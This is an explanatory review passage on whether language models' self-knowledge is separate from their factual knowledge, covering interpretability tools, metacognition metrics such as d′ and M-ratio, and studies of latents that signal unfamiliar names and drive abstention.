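# Self-knowledge and factual knowledge in language models: are they separate capabilities?

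## What would it mean for self-knowledge to be separate from knowledge?

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. During training, it stores many facts about the world in its numerical parameters. *Factual knowledge* here means a model's ability to answer questions correctly, and *self-knowledge* means its ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly. The distinction matters mostly because models *hallucinate*, meaning they give fluent answers that are false or unsupported. A model with good self-knowledge could instead *abstain*, or decline to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether self-knowledge is a separate ability or a by-product of factual knowledge.

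Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Much of the literature discusses the subject as *metacognition*, the capacity of a system to monitor and regulate its own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed that literature in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition. Some studies apply the term to any model that revises its own output, while another reserves a version of the term for a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true.

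### Four things behind one refusal

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, with questions such as "When was the player LeBron James born?" and "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" James is one of the most famous basketball players alive, while Brown does not exist. The chat version of the model declined to answer the question about Brown. That refusal could have come from any of four things, so it is not enough to establish self-knowledge. Studies in this area often measure one of the four and draw conclusions about another.

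*Entity familiarity* is an internal signal of whether the model recognises a named person, place or work. It depends only on the name, so it should be the same whether someone asks for a person's birthday or shoe size. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

*Correctness prediction* is the narrower task of estimating whether the model's answer to a particular question will be right. Familiarity is a poor substitute for it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Barack Obama, a very familiar name. The name occurs alongside Chicago so often in training text that a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu.

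*Answerability* is whether a question has an answer, in the world or in a supplied text, regardless of what the model knows. A question about the birth date of an invented basketball player has no answer. Neither does "In which year did LeBron James win the Tour de France?", even though the name is very familiar. But a reserve player in a minor league sixty years ago did have a birth date, even if the model has never encountered it.

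Finally, the words "I don't know" are just output, and many causes can produce them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes, describes an example from the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ordinarily gives the square root of 27 correctly as 3√3. When told to be a preschool student, it replied "I don't know!" and proposed playing with blocks. The researchers traced part of the reply to internal features for role-playing a child, which strengthened the features for "I don't know".

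So the model might refuse the question about Wilson Brown because the name is unfamiliar, because it estimates that any answer would be wrong, because it somehow registers that no such player exists, or because it was trained to decline certain kinds of question. We can't tell which from the refusal alone.

### How a model recalls a fact

Whether self-knowledge is separate from recall depends on what recall is. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, and at every layer it holds a long vector of numbers for each token. That vector is the token's *hidden state*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe how it changes from one layer to the next:

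h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here a(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and m(ℓ) is the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Because each layer adds to a running total, researchers also call the hidden state the *residual stream*.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out what happens in this stream when a model completes a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and disabled parts of the computation to see what stopped working. Later work has taken a three-step account from this paper.

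When a model processes "Beats Music", the MLPs in its early layers add a good deal of information about the company to the hidden state of the last token. This was measured by converting the hidden state into the fifty vocabulary items that scored highest and counting the share of these that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50% in the later layers. Switching off the early MLPs of GPT-2 cut it by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

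Attention in the middle layers then carries information about the subject to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the next word. When Geva and colleagues blocked this attention, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60%.

Upper layers extract the one attribute needed to complete the prompt. For 68% of the prompts given to GPT-2, the attention output of at least one layer already ranked the final answer first. The same word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so these layers are selecting the attribute rather than copying the word ranked highest there.

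This three-step division follows Cheang and colleagues' retelling. In the original account by Geva and colleagues, carrying and extraction are close to a single operation, and in the middle step the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token before the subject does. Two limits of the account matter more here than this small difference. First, Geva and colleagues used models that are tiny by 2026 standards and studied only correct answers, so their account does not cover what happens when there is nothing to recall. Second, not everything passes through the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found attention heads that derive plausible attributes from the relation alone and hardly respond to the subject, though preliminary results suggested that this independence is weaker in larger models. Such heads would help explain why a prompt about a made-up person's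 birthplace still yields a plausible city.

### Reading and changing hidden states

Most of the evidence on self-knowledge inside models comes from three techniques and one score.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. Researchers run the model on many questions, save the hidden state at some layer, and label each case, for instance by whether the model went on to answer correctly. They fit a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries to predict the label. If the probe also predicts accurately on new questions, the property is readable from that layer.

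Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need labels or a decision in advance about what to look for. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a large dictionary of directions and is trained to use only a few at a time. Each dictionary entry is called a *latent*, and researchers infer what it stands for from the text that activates it. Ferrando and colleagues found latents that are active on names like Wilson Brown and inactive on names like LeBron James. What a latent stands for is still an interpretation, and Barez and colleagues list several ways the method goes wrong, such as splitting one concept over several latents or letting a specific latent absorb a general one.

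*Steering* tests for causal influence by adding a chosen direction d to the hidden state h while the model runs, giving h + αd, where α sets the strength. The researcher then observes how the model's behavior changes. If it changes as predicted, that is evidence of causal influence, but not proof that the model ordinarily works this way. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. Because a change that large could disrupt many things at once, they compared it with equally strong steering along ten random latents.

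The score is *AUROC*, the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Besides the latents for names, Ferrando and colleagues found one that predicts errors on individual questions with an AUROC of 0.73. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, this latent ranks them correctly about 73 times in 100, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

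### Why a successful probe proves less than it seems to

A probe is trained separately from the model it reads, and for a different purpose. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a good probe score shows a correlation between the hidden state and some property, but leaves open whether the model's own predictions depend on that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used synthetic tasks to show that probes can recover a property well above chance even when it is distributed as random noise and is useless for the task. They concluded that models encode some properties incidentally.

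A probe for self-knowledge may also be detecting how famous the subject is, rather than what the model knows. Cheang and colleagues trained a probe on the subject's hidden state in LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, to separate correct answers from hallucinations that had no strong link to the subject. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.91, but they reached 0.87 using the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, which don't depend on the model's internals. Fame could therefore account for most of what looks like the model's access to its own knowledge.

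Stronger tests intervene on the model's hidden state. *Amnesic probing* removes the component that the probe reads and checks whether behaviour changes. *Activation patching* copies that component from one run into another and checks whether the second run then shows the first run's behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that if a removal changes nothing, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

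### Four senses of "separate"

With these tools in hand, the claim that self-knowledge is separate from knowledge turns out to be four claims.

The most modest claim is that self-knowledge has a *distinct representation*: a direction in the hidden state that tracks whether the model knows something, separate from the directions that hold what it knows. Evidence for this would include a direction that works the same way for athletes, films and songs, whose attributes have little in common, or one that researchers can delete without damaging the facts. The claim would be weaker if the apparent signal were only a bulk property of the fact representations themselves. This is a real possibility, because in the middle layers of LLaMA-3-8B, Cheang and colleagues found that the subject's hidden state was about 5% shorter when the model produced a falsehood unconnected to the subject than when it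 answered correctly. A probe could pick up that difference in length even if the model had no dedicated signal.

But a representation can exist without affecting behaviour. To be separate in the sense of having a *distinct causal route*, the signal must affect behaviour by a path of its own. Ideal evidence would show both that changing the signal turns answers into abstentions while the fact stays retrievable by other means, and that disabling the recall of a fact leaves the signal unchanged. If steering produced refusals only by disrupting recall, that would count against a separate route. The findings so far don't fit neatly with either view. Ferrando and colleagues report that strengthening the latent for unknown names makes the attribute-extracting heads attend less to the name. This gives the signal a causal role, but it acts at least partly through the recall mechanism.

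*Independent variation* is a claim about populations of models, so we can test it without looking inside them. Two models with equal accuracy but unequal ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones would support it. So would a series of model sizes in which one ability improves and the other stays flat. If both abilities rose together across model families, the claim would look weak, but that wouldn't show they are one ability, because scale improves many things at once. A model that gets everything right can also get a perfect self-knowledge score by always claiming to know, so a fair comparison has to correct for accuracy. The measures from psychology that Liu and colleagues describe make this correction.

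The claim of *separate trainability* is that developers can improve self-knowledge without adding facts, or add facts without changing self-knowledge. The claim is supported if a model trained to abstain on some subjects also abstains on questions it would get wrong in new subjects, while still giving the correct answers it gave before. Training that only makes the model say "I don't know" more often on every subject counts against the claim, since abstaining more often doesn't make a model better at telling when it should. Even successful training would not show that self-knowledge has a distinct representation, because the training might just connect the words "I don't know" to a signal that recall was already producing.

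Which sense matters depends on the purpose. Trainability is enough for a developer who wants fewer hallucinations, but anyone who wants to rely on a model's reports of its own ignorance also needs the signal to causally affect those reports.

### The rival view: a trace of recall

Even if no part of a model had the function of registering what it knows, recall would still differ between well-known and unknown subjects. A well-known subject gets a richer representation, sends more information to the last token and produces an output concentrated on fewer words. A probe trained on any of these differences would look like a detector of knowledge, even though it was only picking up a side effect of recall.

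Cheang and colleagues give the fullest statement of this view, which is that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored associations, and only indirectly whether the output is true. The view is simple, because developers do not explicitly train language models to represent truth. It also makes a risky prediction, that a false answer produced by a strong association, such as Chicago for Obama's birthplace, will have hidden states similar to those of a correct answer. Cheang and colleagues call these answers *associated hallucinations*, and identified them by blocking attention to the subject and measuring how far the model's output shifted. For LLaMA-3-8B, a probe on the last token distinguished correct answers from unassociated hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated ones with only 0.69. The probability that the model assigned to its answer did worse,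 with an AUROC of 0.86 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.49, about chance, for associated ones. These results largely support the prediction, but 0.69 is still above chance, so a probe may be able to detect something beyond the strength of recall in this model.

Anthropic's researchers raised a related doubt about Claude 3.5 Haiku in a 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online series on model internals. They had found that famous names switch on features for being able to answer and switch off features for being unable to answer. They could not say whether this meant the model was in any deeper way aware of what it knows, or was only making a plausible guess based on the names.

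The timing is evidence against the simplest form of the rival view, in which the signal is left over from attribute extraction. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, latents separate known from unknown names about as well as they ever will by around layer 9. Two of the main heads that extract attributes are in layers 18 and 20, so the signal cannot be left over from their work. It could well be left over from enrichment, the first step of recall, and the timing doesn't rule out that version. The two views also overlap more than their advocates tend to allow, because a trace that later layers use functions as a signal, whatever its origin.

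The cases most likely to settle the question are those where the model recalls a name strongly but gives a wrong answer, or recalls it weakly but gives a right one. This can happen when the model has a fact wrong about someone famous, or happens to have one right about someone obscure. If self-knowledge is only a by-product of recall, it should follow the strength of recall in these cases, whereas a separate capacity for judging answers should follow whether they are correct.

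## How can self-knowledge be measured apart from knowledge?

To test whether self-knowledge and factual knowledge vary independently, researchers need a score for self-knowledge that doesn't rise just because accuracy rises. The most obvious scores do rise this way, but there are better ones from psychology, where researchers faced the same problem when measuring self-knowledge in people.

### Why agreement and calibration mislead

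The most direct way to test self-knowledge is to ask a model whether it knows the answer to a question. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* to evaluate a training method. They gave a model each trivia question in two separate conversations, asking for the answer in one and "Do you know the answer to the following question?" in the other. The simplest score is *raw agreement*, the share of questions on which the model says "yes" and answers correctly or says "no" and answers incorrectly.

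Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly and always claims to know. Its raw agreement is 90%, although its claims carry no information about any particular question. Real models come close to this. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest raw agreement of the three commercial models tested, at 90.7%, but it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored higher by always claiming to know. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would also have scored higher that way.

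Researchers can instead ask for a number. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

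*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses two imaginary models to show the problem with measuring self-knowledge by expected calibration error (ECE). Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right. Its ECE is 0, yet its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Model B gets 80% right, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its right answers are 5 points underconfident and its wrong ones 60 points overconfident, so its ECE is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 points. B scores much worse than A, even though discarding its 60% answers would remove every error.

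Unlike model A, model B has *metacognitive sensitivity*, meaning that its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the more extreme example of someone who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one. This person has perfect sensitivity but very poor calibration. Calibration still matters to a user who takes the 99% at face value, but it doesn't measure whether a model can tell what it knows.

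Training can also improve calibration much more than sensitivity. Park and colleagues applied an existing method for improving calibration to Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model from Alibaba. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 73.3% to 2.1%, but its sensitivity, measured as the AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones, rose only from 0.60 to 0.64. Models of two other sizes showed the same pattern. Calibration and sensitivity are related, but a developer could nearly eliminate calibration error and still leave most of the sensitivity problem unsolved.

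### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people perceive faint signals, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. Applied to a model's claims to know, it starts from two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model claims to know the answer. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of wrongly answered questions for which it makes the same claim. These are *type-2* rates because they concern a judgement about one's own answers, while answering the questions is the type-1 task. The sensitivity score is then:

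d′ type 2 = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The formula assumes that a model has some internal level of confidence on each question and says yes whenever that level passes a threshold. It also assumes that these levels form one bell curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong ones. Under these assumptions, d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations.

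Suppose a model claims to know the answer to 80% of the questions it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. As z-scores, these rates are 0.84 and −0.25, so d′, the difference between them, is about 1.09. If only the model's threshold for claiming to know rose, the rates might fall to 60% and 20%, which convert to 0.25 and −0.84. d′ would still be about 1.09.

Accuracy doesn't enter the formula either. If the model with rates of 80% and 40% answers 90% of questions correctly, its raw agreement is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%. That is 12 points below a model that always says yes, even though only the first model's claims are worth anything. A model with equal hit and false-alarm rates gets a d′ of 0, however accurate it is. (The formula has no value when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so researchers adjust the counts slightly in those cases.)

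This changes the ranking of the commercial models that Park and colleagues tested. They treat a d′ of about 1 as moderate and 2.5 or more as close to perfect. The hit and false-alarm rates below are calculated from other percentages in their results.

| Model | Correct answers | Raw agreement | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
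| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

Gemini drops from first place to last because it claimed to know nearly nine in ten of the answers it got wrong. Claude has the lowest raw agreement mainly because it denied knowing many answers it could give, but its claims were more informative about which answers were right.

Raw agreement can also mislead when a model knows almost nothing. On questions about invented events, Qwen2.5 1.5B was right 1.5% of the time and had a raw agreement of 76%, because it mostly answered no. Park and colleagues then taught it many of the invented facts, and its accuracy rose to 52%. Its raw agreement fell to 54%, even though its self-knowledge as measured by d′ hardly changed (0.23 before, 0.20 after).

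The equal-width assumption is a weak point because, when the widths differ, d′ depends somewhat on where the threshold lies, so a change in caution can look like a change in sensitivity. Cacioli estimated the ratio of the two widths in four open models and got values from 0.78 to 1.18, where 1 would mean equal widths. AUROC avoids this problem by considering every possible threshold, but it needs a graded score, which Park and colleagues computed from the probabilities that a model assigned to the words "Yes" and "No". The two measures can disagree about which model is better. Before any special training, Qwen2.5 3B scored higher than the 1.5B version on d′ (0.29 against 0.20) but lower on AUROC (0.60 against 0.67).

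### Comparing a model with an ideal observer

Neither type 2 d′ nor AUROC adjusts for how easy a model's errors are to notice. On an easy task, the evidence is usually strong for right answers and weak for the few errors, so even a crude confidence estimate will separate them. On a hard task, the evidence may be equally weak for both, and then even perfect self-monitoring can't do much better than chance. A higher score may therefore mean that a model is better at judging its own answers, or just that it is better at the task.

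Psychologists have a measure for this, *meta-d′*, which applies to tasks with two alternatives. Suppose the task is to say whether a sentence is positive or negative. The ordinary d′ comes from the formula above, applied instead to the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive and the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer, one that uses all the available evidence, would need in order to produce the model's pattern of confidence ratings. Both quantities are in standard deviations, so researchers can divide meta-d′ by d′ to get the *M-ratio*. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence that the model had. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, and the ratings reflect only part of that evidence.

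Servajean and Servajean argue for this measure with experiments on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, over at least 10,000 trials for each model and task. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models gave useful confidence ratings, but none used all the available evidence.

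For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, but AUROC did, and was higher on tasks the model did better. Mistral on speech and writing had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on positive and negative texts. When different models did the same task, though, the two measures mostly agreed. The M-ratio's correction for task performance matters most where difficulty varies a lot, as it does when comparing a weak model with a strong one. However, recent work in psychology has challenged the belief that the M-ratio is wholly independent of task performance and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

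The larger difficulty is that most factual questions don't have two alternatives. "Which city does David Soul come from?" has thousands of possible answers and no second kind of trial to compare it with. Some researchers work around this by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives and the level of confidence as the response. But then both d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of correctness against confidence. Cacioli points out that this fixes their ratio near 1 by construction, and that any remaining differences reflect the unequal widths of the two bell curves.

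Cacioli made this mistake in the first version of the same study and replaced the measure in the second. Ranking the models by their original M-ratios gave almost the same order as ranking them by the relative width of their confidence distributions, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The survey by Liu and colleagues still relies on the first version, including its result that the M-ratio and AUROC ranked models in exactly opposite orders, so that part of the survey is out of date.

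The same objection applies to the M-ratios of 0.62 to 0.92 that Dai and Wang (2026) reported for six models in *Beyond 0–100*, because they also computed both quantities from correctness and confidence. Those ratios could be below 1 because of the shape of the distributions rather than poor self-monitoring. They also found, independently of the ratio, that when they asked models for confidence from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions, and 79% of those answers were right. A 101-point scale is not much use if a model uses only a few of the points, which is one reason to take confidence from token probabilities where developers make them available.

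### Measuring information instead

*Normalised metacognitive information*, which Cacioli adapted from work by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, needs neither two alternatives nor bell curves:

normalised metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

The denominator, H(correct), is the entropy of correctness, which measures how uncertain we are whether an answer is right if we know only the model's overall accuracy. It is 1 bit at 50% accuracy and shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. The numerator, I(correct; confidence), is the mutual information between correctness and confidence, which measures how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 0 for model A above, because its confidence never varies, and 1 for model B, because we can always tell from its confidence whether an answer is right.

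The model with hits of 80% and false alarms of 40% falls in between. If it answers half its questions correctly, the starting uncertainty is 1 bit. Its answers have a two in three chance of being right when it claims to know, and a one in four chance when it says it doesn't. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.88 bits, so the claims remove about 0.12 bits, or an eighth of the total. A "moderate" d′ can thus leave a user unsure about most individual answers.

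Small samples inflate the measure because chance patterns look like information. Cacioli corrected for this by shuffling the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times and subtracting the information that the shuffled data seemed to contain. More seriously, the measure adjusts for how often a model is right but not for how hard its errors are to detect. The M-ratio was meant to adjust for that difficulty, but nobody has an equivalent correction for open-ended questions.

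### A study that changed its answer

Cacioli used this measure on four open models: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 3,000 from Natural Questions, which supplied a second test. The models answered every question at seven *temperatures*, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, which made 224,000 trials in all. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer:

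confidence = (1/L) × Σ log p(token)

where L is the length of the answer in tokens. This is a measure of how fluently the answer follows for the model, and a high score need not come from any separate process of self-monitoring.

In the second version of the study, Mistral was the least accurate model but had the most informative confidence, with a score of 0.328, while Gemma was the most accurate and had the least informative confidence, with 0.143. The rank correlation between accuracy and this score was −1.00, and the order was the same on Natural Questions. This would have been strong evidence for separation, since the models that knew the most would have been the worst at judging what they knew. Cacioli was cautious even then. Four models would fall into a perfectly reversed order by chance one time in 24, and a more accurate model might make subtler errors, which would be harder to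 detect however good its self-monitoring.

The main problem was the marking. The program counted an answer as correct only if it matched an accepted answer exactly or nearly, so it could reject a correct answer given as a full sentence. Cacioli already knew that the program made mistakes. An earlier paper on three of the models, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), reported a human check of 1,200 judgements in which the program had missed 30.1% of the correct answers. That paper assumed that the misses were uniform and would not affect comparisons. They were not uniform, because the program penalised long answers and one model was much wordier than the others.

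After Cacioli corrected the marking, the rank correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions. With four models, a correlation of −0.80 means that swapping two neighbouring models in one ranking would make it the exact reverse of the other. Mistral's scores fell the most, for instance from 0.308 to 0.192 on history and politics questions. Cacioli no longer claims an inverse relation.

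Some of the original findings held. The information in the models' confidence still varied 1.98-fold, and Gemma's confidence was still the least informative on both sets of questions. Each model's confidence was least informative about science and technology. It was most informative about popular culture and entertainment for three of the four models, and about sport for instruction-tuned Llama. Gemma's score ranged from 0.079 to 0.275 across subjects, so a single figure for a model's self-knowledge can hide large differences between subjects.

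The practical consequences are clearest when a model can abstain. Cacioli kept only the most confident half of each model's TriviaQA answers. Gemma's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 80.1%, while the instruction-tuned Llama overtook it, rising from 58.4% to 82.8%. Across all four models, a higher information score went with a larger gain.

Evidence from temperature is less convincing. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered accuracy but left the information score nearly flat in three of the four models, which suggests that self-knowledge is separate from knowledge. However, the earlier paper found that AUROC rose with temperature in every condition it tested. The two results are hard to reconcile because the earlier paper used the uncorrected marking, grouped confidence values differently and covered a wider range of temperatures. Changing the temperature also changes the answers, not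 just the confidence in them.

This modestly supports the claim that self-knowledge and factual knowledge vary independently across models. The comparison rests on four small models, all several generations old by late 2026, and the corrected marking program still makes mistakes. When people checked a further 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of those the program had rejected were right. This error rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4, so the 1.98-fold figure could easily change again. The new measure also didn't change any conclusion here, because it ranked the models exactly as AUROC did on both sets of questions.

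### Feelings of knowing in people

Psychologists faced these problems first, when studying the *feeling of knowing*, the sense that one knows something one can't recall at the moment. *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reports two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. Participants tried to recall answers, predicted which of the unrecalled answers they would recognise, and then took a recognition test. Their predictions were fairly accurate. Later studies using this procedure have mostly found that such feelings are informative, though often only modestly.

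Shimamura and Squire (1986) compared groups of patients with amnesia whose memory was similarly poor, and found that the groups differed in how well they could predict what they would recognise. Researchers would like to test for this kind of separation between knowledge and self-knowledge in language models.

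## How does a model detect that it does not recognise a name?

A model cannot have learned a separate signal for every name missing from its training text. If it treats Wilson Brown differently from LeBron James, it must rely on something that unfamiliar names share, or on the absence of something that familiar names share. Ferrando and colleagues searched Gemma 2 for latents that distinguish known names from unknown ones, then changed those latents to see the effect. Anthropic's researchers started with a refusal by Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced it back to the name. Later work has confirmed that models have such a signal but has cast doubt on how much they use it.

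### Searching for the signal

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, along with attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They had Gemma 2 complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and used its answers to sort the entities into known and unknown.

The search used the hidden state at the last token of each name. For every latent in every layer, Ferrando and colleagues calculated how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones:

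s(unknown) = f(unknown) − f(known)

Here f is the share of names in a group that activate the latent. A latent active on 80% of unknown players and 10% of known players would score 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for players. Swapping the two terms gives the score for detecting known names.

A latent might score well on players only because it responds to obscure athletes. To find latents that worked across all four types of entity, the researchers took each latent's worst score across the types and chose the latent whose worst score was highest. They also excluded any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, which has 26 layers, the selected latent for known names was in layer 13 and the one for unknown names was in layer 15. Latents in early layers were less accurate and more specialised.

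The latent for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan", on "20 Angry Men" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". All the words in "20 Angry Men" are common, so the latent can't just be detecting rare words. It is also active on real names that are new, though not reliably. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, it was active 53% of the time in the smaller Gemma 2, and the corresponding latent in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was active 76% of the time. The latents for known names were active on 6% and 13% of the songs, respectively. Some of the new songs may share a title with an older one, which would explain part of the shortfall.

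The latents might instead track how predictable a name's last token is, since famous names are easier to complete. Ferrando and colleagues argue against this because the correlation between the latents and token probability was at most 0.067 in any model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the known-name latent in the smaller Gemma is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a latent that is active so rarely can't correlate strongly with most variables. Even if the tokens that activate it were a full standard deviation more predictable than average, the correlation would be only about 0.08.

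Other researchers have found the same kind of signal. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested the two Gemma latents on 800 names not used to select them, and got AUROCs of 0.87 for the known-name latent and 0.75 for the unknown-name one. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a latent with an AUROC of 0.81 in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger reasoning model, again in the middle layers. Two ordinary probes scored 0.86 and 0.89, but their lead over the latent was within the margin of error, so the latent's advantage is that people can interpret it. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) used a different dataset and also extracted directions associated with inventing facts about unknown entities.

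This is good evidence for a distinct representation because one latent works across all four types of entity, but the labels are a weakness. A model can guess a city's country without knowing the city, or know a film well but fail to recall the attributes tested. Discarding the entities with only one attribute right also makes the two groups look more separate than they are. Since "known" here means that the model recalled facts, the labels can't distinguish recognising a name from recalling facts about it, or either of these from the entity's fame.

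### Changing the signal

Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the latents affect the behaviour of the model's chat version. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and counted abstentions by searching for stock phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information". Without steering, the smaller Gemma 2 abstained on only some questions. It abstained on nearly all of them when they steered it towards the unknown-name latent at the name's last token and at the tokens that close the user's message.

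Removing the unknown-name direction had the opposite effect. When Ferrando and colleagues edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along this direction, the model abstained far less often. Steering towards the known-name latent reduced abstentions only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown where it had previously declined. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any chat training, yet their latents affected whether the chat model abstained. This suggests that chat training linked abstention to a signal that already existed.

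The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, steering towards the known-name latent did not reduce abstentions.

The latents also affect recall. In Gemma, the heads that extract attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones. How much an attention head takes from a token depends on how well a query from the current position matches a key computed from that token's hidden state. Steering towards the unknown-name latent changes a name's key and so reduces attention to the name, even when it is famous. Ferrando and colleagues compared this with steering along ten random latents. The unknown-name latent reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten in the smaller Gemma and all ten in Llama, but only one of the ten in the larger Gemma. The second-best latent in the larger Gemma beat nine of the ten, so the effect was probably present there but not concentrated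 in the top latent.

Ferrando and colleagues found that steering Gemma's known-name and unknown-name latents had a large effect on whether it declined to answer, but only a small one on what it said about its own knowledge. They asked the model questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering towards the unknown-name latent made "yes" less likely for famous names, and steering towards the known-name latent made it slightly more likely for unknown ones.

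### Does the model use the signal at ordinary strength?

The steering in these abstention tests was very strong, and the model's reply could change with the strength used. Leo Barnhorst, for example, is a real basketball player whom the smaller Gemma doesn't know. Asked "Where was born the player Leo Barnhorst?", the unmodified model answered that he was born in Berlin. At a steering strength of 200 it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it couldn't find a player of that name. At 500, which is within the range Ferrando and colleagues used, it described him as a professional soccer player.

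The published steering pushes the unknown-name latent to about 118, far above its normal range. On 400 questions about unknown entities, Che and Li found that the latent had a median value of about 5 before any steering and never exceeded 32. When they set it to 15.5, roughly its 95th percentile, at the last token of the name, abstentions rose from 37.0% to 38.5%, which could easily be chance. Setting it to 118 at the same token raised abstentions to 49.0%.

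Steering the name and everything after it reproduced the published result, raising abstentions from 33% to 79% on another 400 questions. Raising the latent to the same level at one token added only 12 percentage points, so most of the published effect seems to depend on changing the later tokens too. The measured rate also depends on how replies are marked. The original phrase search would have put the steered rate at 92% for the same replies, because it counted some that still gave an answer or were not really abstentions.

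A more natural test is to copy values between real questions. Che and Li paired questions about known and unknown names so that the model abstained more often on the unknown ones. They copied a single value from the unknown name's question into the known name's question and measured how much of the gap in abstention this reproduced. They then copied in the other direction to measure how much of the gap disappeared. Besides the two latents, they tested the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown names, which can capture a signal spread over many latents.

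| Signal | Model | Gap reproduced by copying from unknown to known | Gap removed by copying from known to unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name latent | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
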